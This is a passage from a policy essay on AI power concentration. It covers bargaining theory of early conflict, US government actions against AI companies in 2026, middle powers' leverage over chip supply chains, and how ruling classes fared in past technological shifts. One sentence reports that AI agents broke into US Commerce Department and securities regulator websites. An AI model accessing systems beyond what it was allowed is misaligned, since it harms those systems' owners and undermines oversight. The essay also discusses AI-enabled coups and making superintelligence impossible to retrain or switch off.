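The showdown is wasteful even when the government is right to force it. Suppose the showdown reduces the company's payoff by 0.1 as well, leaving it with an expected 0.28. Both sides would prefer a deal that gave the government 79% of the control in both years, because the government would get 1.50 and the company 0.40. But if D = 0.5, the company could get away with offering the government only 20% in the second year, and would be strongly tempted to. The government foresees this and refuses the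 deal.

The two-year version covers a short time, whereas Fearon's own model has no final year. With the same numbers but no end, the government forces a showdown if its chance of winning will fall by more than about 0.023, a tenth of the earlier threshold. Over two years, a year of full control makes up for much of the government's later loss, but without an end the worse terms last forever. The case for acting early therefore depends mostly on the premise that early choices last. That premise must also hold for victories. If a government's win lasts only until the next election, or until a company abroad catches up, it gains much less by acting early.

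Powell (2006) shows that the same logic explains some coups and civil wars, as well as politicians who make a policy hard to reverse before their opponents take office. Bargaining can break down when power shifts by more from one period to the next than the two sides would together lose by fighting. Suppose both sides care almost as much about the future as the present, and a fight destroys a fraction f of everything at stake. The declining side then fights if D(1 − f) > f, where D is the size of the shift in power. If fighting destroys 20% of the value, D must exceed 0.25. If it destroys 5%, D must exceed about 0.053. A government that could take over a data centre without losing the engineers who run it would therefore act in response to a much smaller shift in power than one that would lose them.

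Fearon's examples also show the limits of the model. German leaders took risks in 1914 partly because they feared Russia's growing army, but Fearon doubts that this fear alone caused the war. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies the model to states racing to build superintelligence and finds a significant risk of war before one of them succeeds. But in the two-year version, a government never attacks if attacking costs it more than 0.52, no matter how much power it expects to lose, and a nuclear war would cost far more than that. Nuclear-armed rivals therefore have much more reason to use export controls or sabotage than to invade.

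Fearon describes several ways to solve this problem. A third party could enforce the deal, as courts do when a ministry sues a supplier. But Powell notes that one Congress can't bind the next, so a company has less reason to trust a government's promise than the government has to trust the company's. The declining side could commit itself to resisting later demands, which would discourage the rising side from making them. Or the rising side could give up some of its new strength, as European powers sometimes did when they let rivals gain territory to match their own. An AI company might do this by letting government inspectors into its data centres.

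Concessions can create a commitment problem too. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands, largely because the Finns thought Stalin would use them to demand more, and the two countries went to war. An AI company might likewise refuse to hand over a copy of its model, even for a harmless purpose, because it would have less to bargain with the next time the government asked for something.

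### What early action costs

Governments also have to weigh the damage that acting does to the industry. Ball made this point after the June 2026 order, in a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026). An AI company spends an enormous amount on training a frontier model and earns back much of it in the few months before rivals catch up. If that period lasts six months, a four-week delay removes about 15% of it. Ball adds that companies are building $100 billion data centres on the assumption that they can sell to nearly the whole world, and that they can't justify spending so much if the US government allows only a few customers.

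If the government delays one AI company by four weeks, that company's rivals gain four weeks, but if it delays all of them equally, each new model comes out later and stays at the frontier longer, so the companies lose less. This holds only if no strong rival is beyond the government's reach, which is why China comes up so often in arguments about slowing AI down.

Each actor can conclude that someone else has to act first. In *Is Anyone in Control of AI?*, Rhodes (2026) observes that the leaders of AI companies say only the government can slow them down, while the government says the market sets the pace. Both add that they couldn't stop even if they wanted to, because of the race with China. Rhodes calls it a myth that nothing can be done. A group of actors may still have time to act together, even if each member would lose by acting alone.

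### Agreeing before anyone knows who will win

It may be easier to agree on limits while nobody knows whom they will restrain. The philosopher John Rawls asked what rules people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what place they would have in society. He thought they would choose rules that protect the worst off, since anyone could end up among them. Countries and companies that don't know who will lead in AI are in a partly similar position.

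Suppose five countries are equally likely to win a race for AI, and the total benefits are 100. The winner would take 96 and leave 1 for each of the others. On average, each country would get 20 from the race, the same as if they had agreed in advance to share equally. But the race gives every country an 80% chance of ending up with 1, so any country that fears ruin more than it values dominance would prefer the agreement.

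Suppose one country pulls ahead and puts its chance of winning at 60%. It can expect 58 from the race, so it will ask for much more than 20 before it agrees to share. The others may become willing to concede more, but each new sign of who is winning makes equal terms harder to reach. Countries can therefore lose the chance of a fair agreement while all of them are still able to act. Most of the world's new AI computing power is going to the United States, so there is already little uncertainty about which country is likely to win. There may be more uncertainty about which of the leading American companies will.

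An early agreement still has a commitment problem, because the winner may break its word. The parties therefore need to set up restraints in advance that will work even if the winner no longer wants to cooperate. Davidson and colleagues recommend rules for the legitimate use of AI, technical measures to enforce them, and giving several actors the power to prevent a coup. If a legislature, the courts and rival companies can all inspect the most capable models, no winner can secretly make them loyal to itself.

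Agreements between countries are harder to check. *The closing window for AI governance*, by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, explains that satellites can find large data centres but can't show whether a company is training a harmless language model or a military one. Without a way to check, each country may suspect the others of cheating and cheat as well.

### The case for waiting

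Acting early also means acting with little knowledge of a technology's effects. David Collingridge described this dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't foresee which changes it needs. By the time its harms are clear, it is so much a part of the economy that changing it is slow and expensive.

A regulator facing the dilemma might see two equally likely dangers, only one of which is real, and each of which needs a different rule. The right rule would prevent $100 billion of damage that begins in two years. Either rule would cost companies $10 billion now, but $60 billion in two years, once they have built their businesses without it. If the regulator guesses now, the expected benefit is 0.5 × 100 − 10 = $40 billion. If it waits two years and learns which danger is real, the benefit is 100 − 60 = $40 billion. The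 information gained by waiting is worth $50 billion, the same as the extra cost.

Collingridge advised favouring decisions that people can correct later. If the regulator adopts one rule now and can switch to the other in two years for $15 billion, the expected benefit rises to $82.5 billion.

CFG argues that time is short, but that the EU has acted too early in some respects. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, took more than three years to pass and will be difficult to amend. CFG cites estimates that the computing power used to train AI models and the efficiency of the algorithms together improve 12- to 15-fold a year. That compounds to about 1,700- to 3,400-fold over three years. Capability doesn't grow in proportion to these inputs, but a law written at the start of that period will probably address the wrong systems by the end. CFG wants governments to hire more technical experts and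 revise their policies faster.

This advice conflicts with the reason for hurrying. In the window argument, early rules are valuable because they last, but a mistaken rule can last just as long. And if a rule is easy to change, whoever is more powerful in five years can change it for good or bad reasons. A partial answer is to make the details easy to revise, but not by the party the rule restrains. For example, a technical agency could update the mandatory tests for AI models every six months, while only the legislature could abolish them. This protects the rule as long as the companies don't control the agency and the president doesn't control the legislature.

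### Anthropic's eighteen months

People have warned before that time to act was running out. In *The Case for Targeted Regulation*, published in October 2024, Anthropic urged governments to act on AI within eighteen months because the time left to prevent risks in advance was shrinking fast. Anthropic wanted narrow rules, such as requiring developers to publish safety policies. It also warned that delay could lead to hasty, badly designed regulation that held back progress without making AI safer.

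By the time the eighteen months ended in April 2026, developers of general-purpose models in the EU had new duties under the AI Act, though the EU had passed that law before Anthropic's appeal. California had adopted a law in September 2025 requiring large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, much as Anthropic had wanted. The US Congress had passed nothing comparable.

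If Anthropic meant that governments would lose the ability to act, it was wrong, because the US government forced the company to suspend its newest models about six weeks after the deadline. The warning about hasty regulation has held up better. According to Lambert, an executive branch with very little technical talent judges releases on "vibes". Görgen (2026) reports in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* that AI executives and President Trump signed a "morally binding" commitment in September 2026 that leaves audits to the companies' own boards. No public authority receives reports or can impose penalties.

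The American government went from a sudden ban to self-regulation in less than four months. Both policies came after OpenAI and others had built much more capable agents. Görgen notes that some of these agents got into websites of the US Department of Commerce and the securities regulator in the middle of the year. A national law passed in 2025 might have produced steadier oversight, but nobody can know whether it would have prevented those intrusions.

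Anthropic may also have helped its own prediction come true. Lambert thinks the company's repeated warnings, including comparisons of AI to nuclear weapons, brought this style of government forward by 6 to 12 months of AI progress. Lambert also thinks the administration had a political grudge against the company. One episode with so many causes can't show how long established powers usually have to act, but it does show that a government can fail to write careful rules in time and still have plenty of power to impose crude ones.

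### Influence that grows or returns

People can gain influence over AI by using it, so their influence doesn't have to fall as AI improves. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) argues that many people on the left, and recently some on the right, are making themselves less relevant to AI's development by refusing to engage with it or admit what it can do. A teachers' union that knows AI systems well can bargain over how a school uses them, while one that refuses to discuss AI has little say in which system the school buys. How much time such groups have matters less than how they use it, and they are likely to lose influence if they wait for the technology to go away.

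Adoption helps most against rivals who haven't adopted AI. It can still leave the adopter more dependent on its supplier.

Lost influence can also come back. In the March conversation with Lambert, Ball was pessimistic about open-weight models for the next five years but optimistic about them in the long run, because cheaper models eventually become good enough for most purposes. If he is right, a country without its own frontier model could lose influence for several years and then recover much of it. That gives it less reason to force a confrontation now. It should mainly avoid commitments that would outlast its years of reduced influence, such as a 20-year contract that prevents it from changing suppliers.

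Crises sometimes give governments a second chance to act. Mukunda, in *AI компаниите се борят за властта на правителствата*, the Bulgarian version of a Bloomberg column, recalls the power of the British East India Company. It had about 260,000 soldiers, twice as many as the British army, and in the 1770s almost a quarter of MPs owned its shares or took its money. Yet after the Indian revolt of 1857, Britain nationalised the company and took over its land and army.

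This came far too late for the people the company ruled. The company had raised taxes in Bengal during the famine of 1769–70, which killed at least a million people, and it stayed in power for more than 80 years afterwards. The revolt began among the company's own Indian soldiers. If a company used AI systems in place of soldiers, there might be no revolt to give the state a chance to act. CFG fears that countries will cooperate on AI only after a serious incident, but this assumes they would still be able to cooperate afterwards.

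### Who gains from urgency

The claim that time is running out is useful to anyone who wants more power. A president who says there are only months left can ask for emergency powers that a legislature would otherwise debate for a year. A company can use the same deadline to argue that it must build the most capable AI before someone worse does. Ball thinks that governments have legitimate security reasons to control AI but will also want control for "bad power-seeking reasons", and expects the struggle to last for decades.

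nonplus (2026), in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, gives some rough probabilities. The pseudonymous author puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Most of this risk involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and a democratic leader who teams up with a leading AI company. Routes through a company leader alone come to about 8%, mainly because the company's own government can see the danger and has the means to stop it.

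These figures mix gut estimates with a simple model, so they are weak evidence about the size of the risk. They still show how a measure against companies could backfire. If a new emergency power halved the 8% risk from company leaders, it would remove 4 percentage points. But the routes that involve a head of government account for at least 12 points, so if the same power made them a third more likely, it would add at least 4 points and cancel the benefit. However, the 8% is so low because governments can stop companies, and a government that did nothing about companies would lose that ability.

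Exaggerated forecasts can also cause the conflict they predict. In the two-year model, a government whose chance of winning will actually fall by 0.2 should wait. If exaggerated forecasts convince it that the drop will be 0.5, it forces a showdown that leaves both sides worse off than they could have been. A company that expects this may hide its progress or rush to get out of the government's reach, which gives the government more reason for its fear.

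Legislators can guard against this by asking whether a proposal would also restrain the people calling for it. A president who asks for sole power to switch models on and off is proposing no new restraint on the president. A law that let courts and the legislature inspect both the companies' models and the government's own would restrain the president too, and legislators could pass it just as quickly.

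## How long countries without frontier AI keep their bargaining power

The most detailed arguments that countries have limited time to bargain are about middle powers, meaning advanced economies other than the United States and China, such as Japan, Germany, South Korea and Britain. These countries build few or no frontier models, but they own things that the leading AI companies need. They can trade those things for access to AI only while the United States can't easily replace what they offer.

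### What middle powers can withhold

The strongest asset of countries without frontier AI is their role in the chip supply chain, above all the Dutch company ASML's monopoly on the most advanced lithography machines. Negele and colleagues report that the laser system in one of these machines has 457,329 parts, and that Nikon and Canon failed to build a rival machine after spending billions of dollars.

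The value of threatening an embargo depends on how much it would cost the United States each year and how long it would take to develop a substitute. If an embargo would cost American companies $100 billion a year and a substitute would take ten years, the threat is worth up to $1 trillion. If AI engineers cut the ten years to two, the threat is worth up to $200 billion. But if chips have by then become valuable enough that the embargo would cost $500 billion a year, it is still worth up to $1 trillion. So this kind of bargaining power could hold steady for years, then fall quickly once AI and robots can build the embargoed machines.

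Europe can't freely threaten an embargo even now. ASML depends on its American laser division, US export law covers many foreign goods made with American technology, and Europe relies on the United States for defence, cloud computing and energy. National governments also make most export control decisions, so no EU body can simply order an embargo.

Middle powers can also bargain with access to their markets. The EU accounts for about 17% of world output, and AI companies need foreign sales to pay for training. This leverage shrinks if AI makes the American economy grow faster than others. If the US economy grew 10% a year and the EU's grew 2%, the European market would halve relative to the American one in about nine years.

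Anton Leicht, who studies the politics of AI at the Carnegie Endowment, told 80,000 Hours in June 2026 that middle powers should look for bottlenecks in industry. If AI designs a new medicine, somebody still has to test it and build the plant that makes it, and European, Japanese and South Korean companies are good at this. But the United States would have an incentive to rebuild its own industry and cut them out, as Reed (2026) notes in a summary of the interview, and capable robots would make rebuilding cheaper.

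Leicht also wants countries to offer sites for data centres. A country would help an AI company build a gigawatt of capacity within about two years, and the company would promise it the same models that American customers get. He prefers deals with companies to deals with the US government, which brought food standards into talks on a technology agreement with Britain. A company with a data centre in the host country would also have a reason to lobby Washington against cutting that country off. The two-year schedule would be hard to meet in Europe, where Negele and colleagues put the average approval time for a new data centre at about 48 months. The offer also loses value if AI companies stop being short of computing power.

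### How far behind they are

Negele and colleagues, whose evidence ends in November 2025, estimate that European models trail the best American and Chinese ones by 6 to 12 months. The EU hosts about 5% of the world's AI computing power, although this figure comes from a dataset that covers only 10–20% of AI supercomputers. EU start-ups received about 6% of global investment in AI start-ups in the first half of 2024. Europe is much further behind in sales. OpenAI's annualised revenue was $10 billion in June 2025, while Mistral, the leading European developer, expected $60 million for the year.

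Europe may also notice important changes late. The EU's AI Office has no mandate to work on national security, and it started with €46 million, less than half the initial budget of Britain's AI Security Institute. Negele and colleagues conclude that Europe isn't adequately prepared for AGI and want the Commission's president to order a full report on what to do.

The gap in spending has grown since then. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) projects that five American companies will invest more than $700 billion in 2026, much of it in AI infrastructure. The EU announced in February 2025 that it wanted €20 billion for very large AI data centres. When it opened the tender in July 2026, it offered up to €10 billion of public money and hoped that private investors would add at least €20 billion. South Korea has done better with modest resources. Its science ministry counts eight notable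 Korean models from 2025, against 59 American and 35 Chinese ones, though the Korean models don't match the best American and Chinese models.

### How governments reacted in June 2026

Access to the most capable models was already uneven before the US government restricted it. Anthropic had first offered Mythos, a model that is very good at finding software flaws, mainly to American technology companies and banks. Britain's AI Security Institute also got access, but Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) warned on 3 June that most governments and central banks could come to depend on American firms for their cybersecurity. It advised middle powers to share information and negotiate as a bloc, because siding with one superpower wouldn't guarantee them the best models in a crisis.

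Nine days later the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreigners from Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and the company suspended both models for everyone. President Macron of France called the order "strictly nationalist" in some regards but welcomed American recognition of the dangers, according to Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?*. Prime Minister Narendra Modi of India said democratic countries must have access.

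At the opening dinner of the summit in France of the G7, a group of seven large rich democracies, officials and the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to advanced American models. Diplomats told Reuters that these partners could be countries or companies (The Straits Times, *G-7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access to cutting-edge US AI models*). Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, argued that European use of the best models served both sides (The Straits Times, *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*). The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind proposed a US-led alliance to set rules for AI, and Canada supported them, but a lunch at the summit produced nothing binding (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*).

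In these accounts, the allies asked for access and didn't threaten to withhold anything in return. Leicht thinks Washington hadn't seriously considered them. They lost access as a side effect of a domestic dispute, which is a bad sign for anyone who hopes mutual dependence will restrain the United States. But American customers lost the models too, and Leicht worries more about a future order that cuts off only foreign customers.

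Anthropic had restored access by early July. Fortune's *Anthropic Fable and Mythos are restored* (2026) argues that the damage to trust will last because foreign customers now know they need a fallback. The European Commission's July action plan included ways to secure access to advanced AI, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*.

### Davidson's two stages

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, set out a plan for middle powers in a Forethought newsletter. He expects American companies to develop superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, and thinks the United States could end up producing something like 99% of the world's output. Until then, he argues, the United States needs its allies to beat China.

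In the first stage of Davidson's proposal, middle powers would keep as much economic and military strength as they can. They would help the United States and insist on the same commercial access to frontier AI as American companies, with comparable access for their armed forces. They would host data centres, buy shares in AI companies, and use so much AI that cutting them off would be expensive. If the United States still refused this access, they would threaten to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. Davidson admits that this is far outside what politicians would now consider.

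Access to frontier AI might be enough for countries that don't build it. AI creates value in combination with factories, experts and brands, most of which are outside the United States. Suppose AI adds $10 trillion a year to world output, AI companies keep 20% of it, and 70% of the rest arises in other countries. Those countries gain $5.6 trillion a year. But if AI can supply the expertise and run the factories, and AI companies keep 80%, those countries gain only $1.4 trillion.

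The United States might also break a promise to share access once it no longer needs allies. Davidson suggests that allies could demand kill switches that would let them destroy American data centres if they lost access.

The second stage applies if the United States is heading for total dominance anyway. Middle powers would demand a pause and, more importantly, that superintelligence be built to refuse to help any country attack them or interfere with their sovereignty. They would fall far behind economically, but their citizens could still be rich and free. The United States would give up only the option of using superintelligence against them in these ways, which Davidson thinks it doesn't much want.

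The AI's refusal would bind the United States only if no future president could retrain it, switch it off, replace it or bomb its data centres. In effect, meeting the demand would require Americans to hand military and political power to AI permanently. Checking this would be like predicting who would win a civil war. Davidson thinks a gradual handover is more realistic.

Delay weakens the plan because the United States keeps pulling further ahead, so a threat from its allies would hurt it less each year. In the second stage, middle powers would therefore ask for the largest concession when they have the least to offer. Davidson proposes starting now with smaller requests, such as asking to see the rules that govern the US government's AI and asking that military AI be required to obey international law. These requests would be worth making even if superintelligence never arrived.

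The threat to turn to China could also backfire. Brookings advises against using supply chains to apply pressure, because that would invite the confrontation that middle powers need to avoid. Japan, South Korea and the EU have all joined Pax Silica, an American initiative on AI supply chains. Reuters reported in August 2026 that the State Department had drafted a letter telling members they can't also belong to "duplicative initiatives" that conflict with Pax Silica. The letter may never have gone out. Middle powers can already download Chinese open-weight models close to the frontier without changing sides, which gives them a fallback for ordinary work but not for the newest capabilities.

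### A frontier developer of their own

In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) estimates that allied democracies would need about $500 billion over four years to build frontier AI themselves. He stresses that this is a guess at the order of magnitude.

| Item | Cost in billions of dollars |
| --- | --- |
| About 3 million advanced Nvidia chips and their data centres | 275–300 |
| Rented computing power and existing supercomputers | 25 |
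| Staff | 65 |
| Parts of existing AI companies | 25 |
| Energy and grid improvements | 13 |
| Access to American AI agents | 3 |
| Payments to win over voters, industries and host regions | 80 |

Even if the EU paid the full $500 billion alone, in equal annual instalments, each would be about 0.6% of its annual output. Leicht would start with the EU, Canada and Australia, because he doubts that Britain, Japan and South Korea would reliably resist American pressure. Members would commit most of the money in advance and couldn't take it back if Washington offered them a better deal.

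Funding the project would be easier than getting the American chips it needs. If the United States stopped selling them, the coalition would withhold lithography machines and materials, in the hope that Nvidia would lobby for sales to resume. Davidson wants to exchange the same leverage for access, and a country can't credibly promise ASML's machines in return for both chips and access. The project would also need American coding agents until it had built its own.

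Some of these inputs are getting harder to obtain. Researchers who leave American companies take useful methods with them, but those companies are dividing their work into more secretive teams and giving more of it to AI. According to Reed, Leicht expects the price to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay, so a project that cost $500 billion in June 2026 would cost about $600 billion by December.

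Leicht rejects the cheaper option of building models that stay a few months behind the frontier. If the United States keeps its best models secret, followers can't copy them. If it sells them freely, buying them is cheaper than building an inferior model. This argument leaves out a temporary loss of access, which is roughly what happened in June. A hospital or tax office that has an older model can manage with it for a few weeks. Leicht grants that such models are useful for work that doesn't need the frontier.

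He doesn't expect any of this to happen. Finance ministries would have to borrow for a speculative project with no clear customers, and Washington and their own voters might turn against it. In *The Future's Not Set*, guywj calls the essay the best thing written on the subject but warns that it could become a case for doing nothing.

### Using AI well instead of building it

Four months before the suspension, *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argued that middle powers can still compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. These countries have working industries and civil services to improve, and they don't need to spend heavily on a race to build frontier AI that they could not win. The summary on the Foundation for American Innovation's website lists what they still have to work out: how to guarantee access, how to reform public institutions,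 which bottlenecks to occupy, and how to support citizens when income moves from workers to capital and abroad to the countries that build AI.

The June order made guaranteed access look harder to get, and the other three tasks matter much less without it. Adopting AI well also requires unpopular reforms. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that governments should make it easier for workers to change jobs. He fears that if they protect existing jobs, unemployment may stay at 5% for a year or two and then jump to 15% when uncompetitive firms collapse.

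As a compromise between building and buying, Brookings wants middle powers to develop AI for hospitals, power grids, railways and ports, where customers care who controls the system as well as what it costs. China would be hard to beat on price, since it installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024. Japan has begun with Noetra, a project with 44 investors that builds models for robotics, but the project's planned computing cluster depends on about 27,500 Nvidia chips. Brookings estimates that a serious joint effort would need several hundred billion dollars, so this more modest aim could cost nearly as much as Leicht's moonshot.

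### Stopping superintelligence altogether

Amadori and co-authors think middle powers should try to prevent anyone from building superintelligence. Their earlier work, *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, assumes that the best AI will also improve AI fastest, so the leader's advantage keeps growing. A race between superpowers then ends in one of three ways: one side dominates the world, people lose control of AI, or a country that is falling behind starts a war to stop the leader.

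A middle power can ally with one side, a strategy that Amadori and co-authors call the "Vassal's Wager". The strategy succeeds only if the ally wins, keeps control of its AI, avoids a major war and then respects the smaller country's independence. If each of these four conditions had an independent 80% chance of being met, the strategy would succeed about 41% of the time.

*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes a treaty whose members would accept inspections and restrict trade in AI hardware, software and services with non-members. If a non-member pursued dangerous AI research, all members would respond together, first with tighter export controls and eventually with complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, they could treat the research as an armed attack and claim a right to self-defence. Acting jointly would spread any retaliation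 across the group.

The treaty would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's output and 20% of its population. The EU, Japan and Britain could together meet the output requirement. But even with South Korea, Canada and Australia, they have less than a tenth of the world's population, so the treaty couldn't take effect without India or several other populous countries.

Timing matters here for a different reason than in Davidson's plan. Sanctions work only while a superpower values trade more than its chance of winning. Once it believes superintelligence is close, it may accept enormous temporary losses, and Amadori and co-authors concede that even complete isolation might not stop it. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht says they are honest about what prevention would take, but he sees no way the US government would let other countries dictate its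 AI policy.

### If there is no intelligence explosion

Amadori and co-authors' three outcomes depend on AI automating most AI research. If progress levels off before that, they say, access to AI no longer decides everything and the future becomes harder to predict. Davidson's second stage is meant to survive extreme dominance, which also depends on very fast growth. Leicht's project makes sense even without explosive progress, as long as frontier models give their owners a decisive advantage and the United States can't be trusted to share them.

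The faster AI raises output, the more a country loses by getting it late. Suppose a country always gets new AI six months after the United States, and its output depends only on the AI it has. If AI raises output by 3% a year, the country produces about 1.5% less than it would with immediate access. If output doubles every year, the country produces 29% less, and if output doubles every month, 98% less. Leicht notes that a few months may hardly matter while a new product still takes two years to reach the market.

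Even if AI advances slowly, middle powers would still depend on foreign suppliers, because ordinary switching costs are enough to lock them in. Brookings warns that Europe could spend years arguing over who gets the data centres while American and Chinese systems become too deeply embedded to remove.

A government that expects an intelligence explosion has to bargain before its machines and materials lose their value. But if it expects progress to take decades, it has more reason to hold back a supply-chain threat, because using the threat encourages the other side to build a substitute. Since the Netherlands stopped exporting its best lithography machines to China, China's leading chipmaker has used older ones to make fairly advanced chips, and Chinese companies are trying to build their own machines.

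## What happened to ruling groups in earlier technological changes

Both sides in the dispute over entrenchment appeal to history. Beren Millidge argues that today's owners will lose their share, citing Britain's landowners, who were the richest people in the country when industrialisation began but had fallen behind by the time it ended. People who expect old advantages to last can point to families that lost most of what they had in a war or revolution but whose grandchildren still did well. Both views can be right, because a class can lose its lead while many of its families stay comfortable, and because wealth and political power often change hands at different times.

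### How Britain's landowners fell behind

Doepke and Zilibotti (2008), in *Occupational Choice and the Spirit of Capitalism*, collect figures on the relative decline of landowners' wealth. Landowners made up 95% of the 189 people who died between 1809 and 1858 with more than a million pounds, but the landed elite made up only 7% of the 273 who died as millionaires between 1900 and 1939. In 1810 the average gentleman's estate was more than three times as large as that of the average merchant or industrialist, but by 1875 it was 16% smaller.

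Land rents rose substantially over the period, and the fall after 1878 undid only part of the rise. The landowners fell behind because other people's wealth grew faster. They had enough money to invest in industry. Early factories needed so little capital that, by one historian's estimate, two rich families of the fifteenth century could have paid for the entire Industrial Revolution. Yet only 2.3% of the founders of large industrial firms between 1750 and 1850 came from the peerage and gentry, while 85% came from the middle class. Lords who had coal or iron under their fields mostly leased the site for a regular payment.

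The usual theories of economies with scarce credit do not easily explain this, because in them the rich take up new investments first. Doepke and Zilibotti argue that the classes had learned different habits. In their model, parents decide how much patience and taste for leisure to teach their children. Patience is worth most to a child whose income will come late in life. Suppose an artisan's son will earn £20 in the first half of his career, as an apprentice and journeyman, and £80 in the second half, while a landowner's son will receive £50 in each. If a boy values later money at half its amount, teaching him to value it at 70% is worth 0.2 × 80 = £16 to the artisan's son but only £10 to the landowner's. The landowner gains more from teaching his son to enjoy leisure, such as fox-hunting, than from teaching him patience.

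For centuries these habits had little effect on who was rich, because there was not much to invest in. Suppose a new kind of mill then appears that pays £200 after ten years for every £100 invested. Someone who discounts the future by 5% a year values that payment at £123 today and invests, while someone who discounts it by 10% a year values it at £77 and spends the money instead.

Doepke and Zilibotti infer the patience of eighteenth-century landowners from their behaviour, because nobody measured it. A rival explanation is that entail, a legal restriction, prevented the owners of most large estates from selling or splitting them. But they could mortgage their land, and one observer in 1847 thought that between half and two-thirds of English land carried a mortgage. Owners could have used these loans to buy railway shares, but most used them to pay for marriages, houses and entertaining,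 which supports the explanation based on habits.

Today's rich should lose less to newcomers than these landowners did. The landed families bought few government bonds and little stock in the East India Company, whereas wealthy people in modern industrial countries own a disproportionate share of most kinds of asset. No entail prevents them from selling an office block to buy shares in an AI company. Early industrialists could grow by reinvesting their profits, but the leading AI developers have had to raise tens of billions of dollars from people who already had money. However, an investor who leases a site to an AI company for a fixed rent, or lends it money at fixed interest, still misses the growth, as lords who leased out their coal seams did.

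The same model predicts that the winners' descendants will fall behind in turn. A founder's grandchildren can live on the family firm, so their parents have less reason to teach them to work hard. A study of 1,149 British business leaders born between 1789 and 1937 found that third-generation owners did clearly worse than founders. Christiano imagines AI managers running the family's investments as the founder wished. With such managers, the family would no longer lose its position because its heirs were lazy.

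Landowners also had a long time to adjust. The midpoints of the two periods in the millionaire figures are 86 years apart. If Britain's economy grew by about 2% a year, it became about 5.5 times larger in that time. At 30% a year, an economy grows that much in six and a half years. Owners would then have a few years to recognise the new assets and move their money, rather than the three generations British families had. But some causes of the landowners' ruin, such as debts that built up from father to son, would not speed up with the economy.

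### How long they kept political power

British landowners controlled the state long after they had lost their lead in wealth. *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2006) describes a series of concessions. Parliament extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884, and in 1846 it repealed the Corn Laws, which had kept grain prices high to benefit landowners. The House of Lords protected landed interests until after the Liberals came to power in 1906, more than thirty years after the average merchant or industrialist had become richer than the average gentleman.

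A group can therefore keep power through offices and vetoes after it has lost its economic lead. A legislature might keep its authority over AI companies for decades after their owners have become far richer than anyone else in the country. But Britain's landowners gave way gradually because industry had created rich businessmen and a powerful working class, and both could make trouble if Parliament ignored them. AI that replaces labour would create rich businessmen but no powerful working class. A parliament might then have to make concessions to AI companies and have much less reason to make any to voters.

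### Families that lost their wealth and recovered

The American Civil War destroyed a large part of the Southern elite's wealth in a few years. Before the war, enslaved people made up about half of all wealth in the South. Emancipation eliminated that wealth, and the government compensated owners only in the District of Columbia. Between 1860 and 1870, the wealth of white Southern households fell by 38% at the median and by 75% at the 90th percentile.

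Ager, Boustan and Eriksson (2019), in *The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock*, asked whether the slaveholders' descendants stayed poorer. They linked census records to follow about 200,000 white household heads from 1860 to 1870, 350,000 sons to 1900 and 130,000 grandsons to 1940. To separate the effect of emancipation from the effect of having been rich, they compared families at the same percentile of wealth in 1860, some with more of it in slaves and others with more in land, buildings or merchants' stock. For most families they had to guess who owned slaves from how common slaveholding was among people with the same surname in the same county. For a smaller group they found the owner's name in the census of slaveholders.

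Near the top of the wealth distribution, families with slaveholding surnames had about 15% less wealth in 1870 than families without them that had previously been equally rich. They were only about 40 percentage points more likely to have owned slaves, so the loss for a slaveholder was about 15 / 0.4, or 38%. If the loss had passed to sons at the rate that wealth usually did at the time, sons with slaveholding surnames would still have been 5–8% behind in 1900, but the estimated gap was almost zero. Ager and colleagues conclude in the version published in 2021 that the sons had almost entirely recovered by 1900 and that the grandsons had completely converged by 1940.

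Connections probably explain much of this. Slaveholders' sons tended to marry into other slaveholding families, often ones that had lost less than their own. Historians have found similar links in business. In North Carolina, more than 60% of the mill owners in the growing textile industry came from prominent planter or farming families. Ager and colleagues think inherited business talent is a less likely explanation, partly because the sons also recovered in towns, where the comparison families had often been merchants and manufacturers.

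The recovery was relative to other white Southerners, and the whole region had become poorer. In 1870 white Southerners had at least 50% less wealth than Northerners who had been equally rich ten years earlier, and their sons still showed about a quarter of that loss in 1900. The figures for sons are estimates based on occupation and place, because the census stopped recording wealth after 1870. Most planters had also kept their land, because plans to divide it among the people they had enslaved failed.

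They also regained much of their political power. Former slaveholders lobbied for laws that restricted the movement of freed workers and gave landowners first claim on tenants' crops. *Persistence of Power, Elites and Institutions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2008) uses the South as one of its examples of "captured democracy", in which elections continue but economic rules favour the old elite. The same could happen with AI, because a company that loses a fight over who may vote or stand for office can still win one over taxes or data-centre permits.

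China's revolutions took more from the old elite, because the Communist government seized its land and later denied its children much of their schooling. *Persistence through Revolutions* (Alesina, Seror and colleagues, 2020) used digitised archives, censuses and household surveys to compare three generations. According to NBER's summary, *Riches to Rags and Back Again*, children of the former elite earned 18% less than their peers. But the grandchildren earn about 16% more than people from other families. Alesina and colleagues think the grandchildren recovered because families passed on knowledge and a belief in hard work, and because networks of relatives survived. NBER gives the example of Huang, the founder of GOME Electronics, whose father was poor and had no formal education. Huang collected trash as a child, won a place at a prestigious university and became one of the richest men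 in China.

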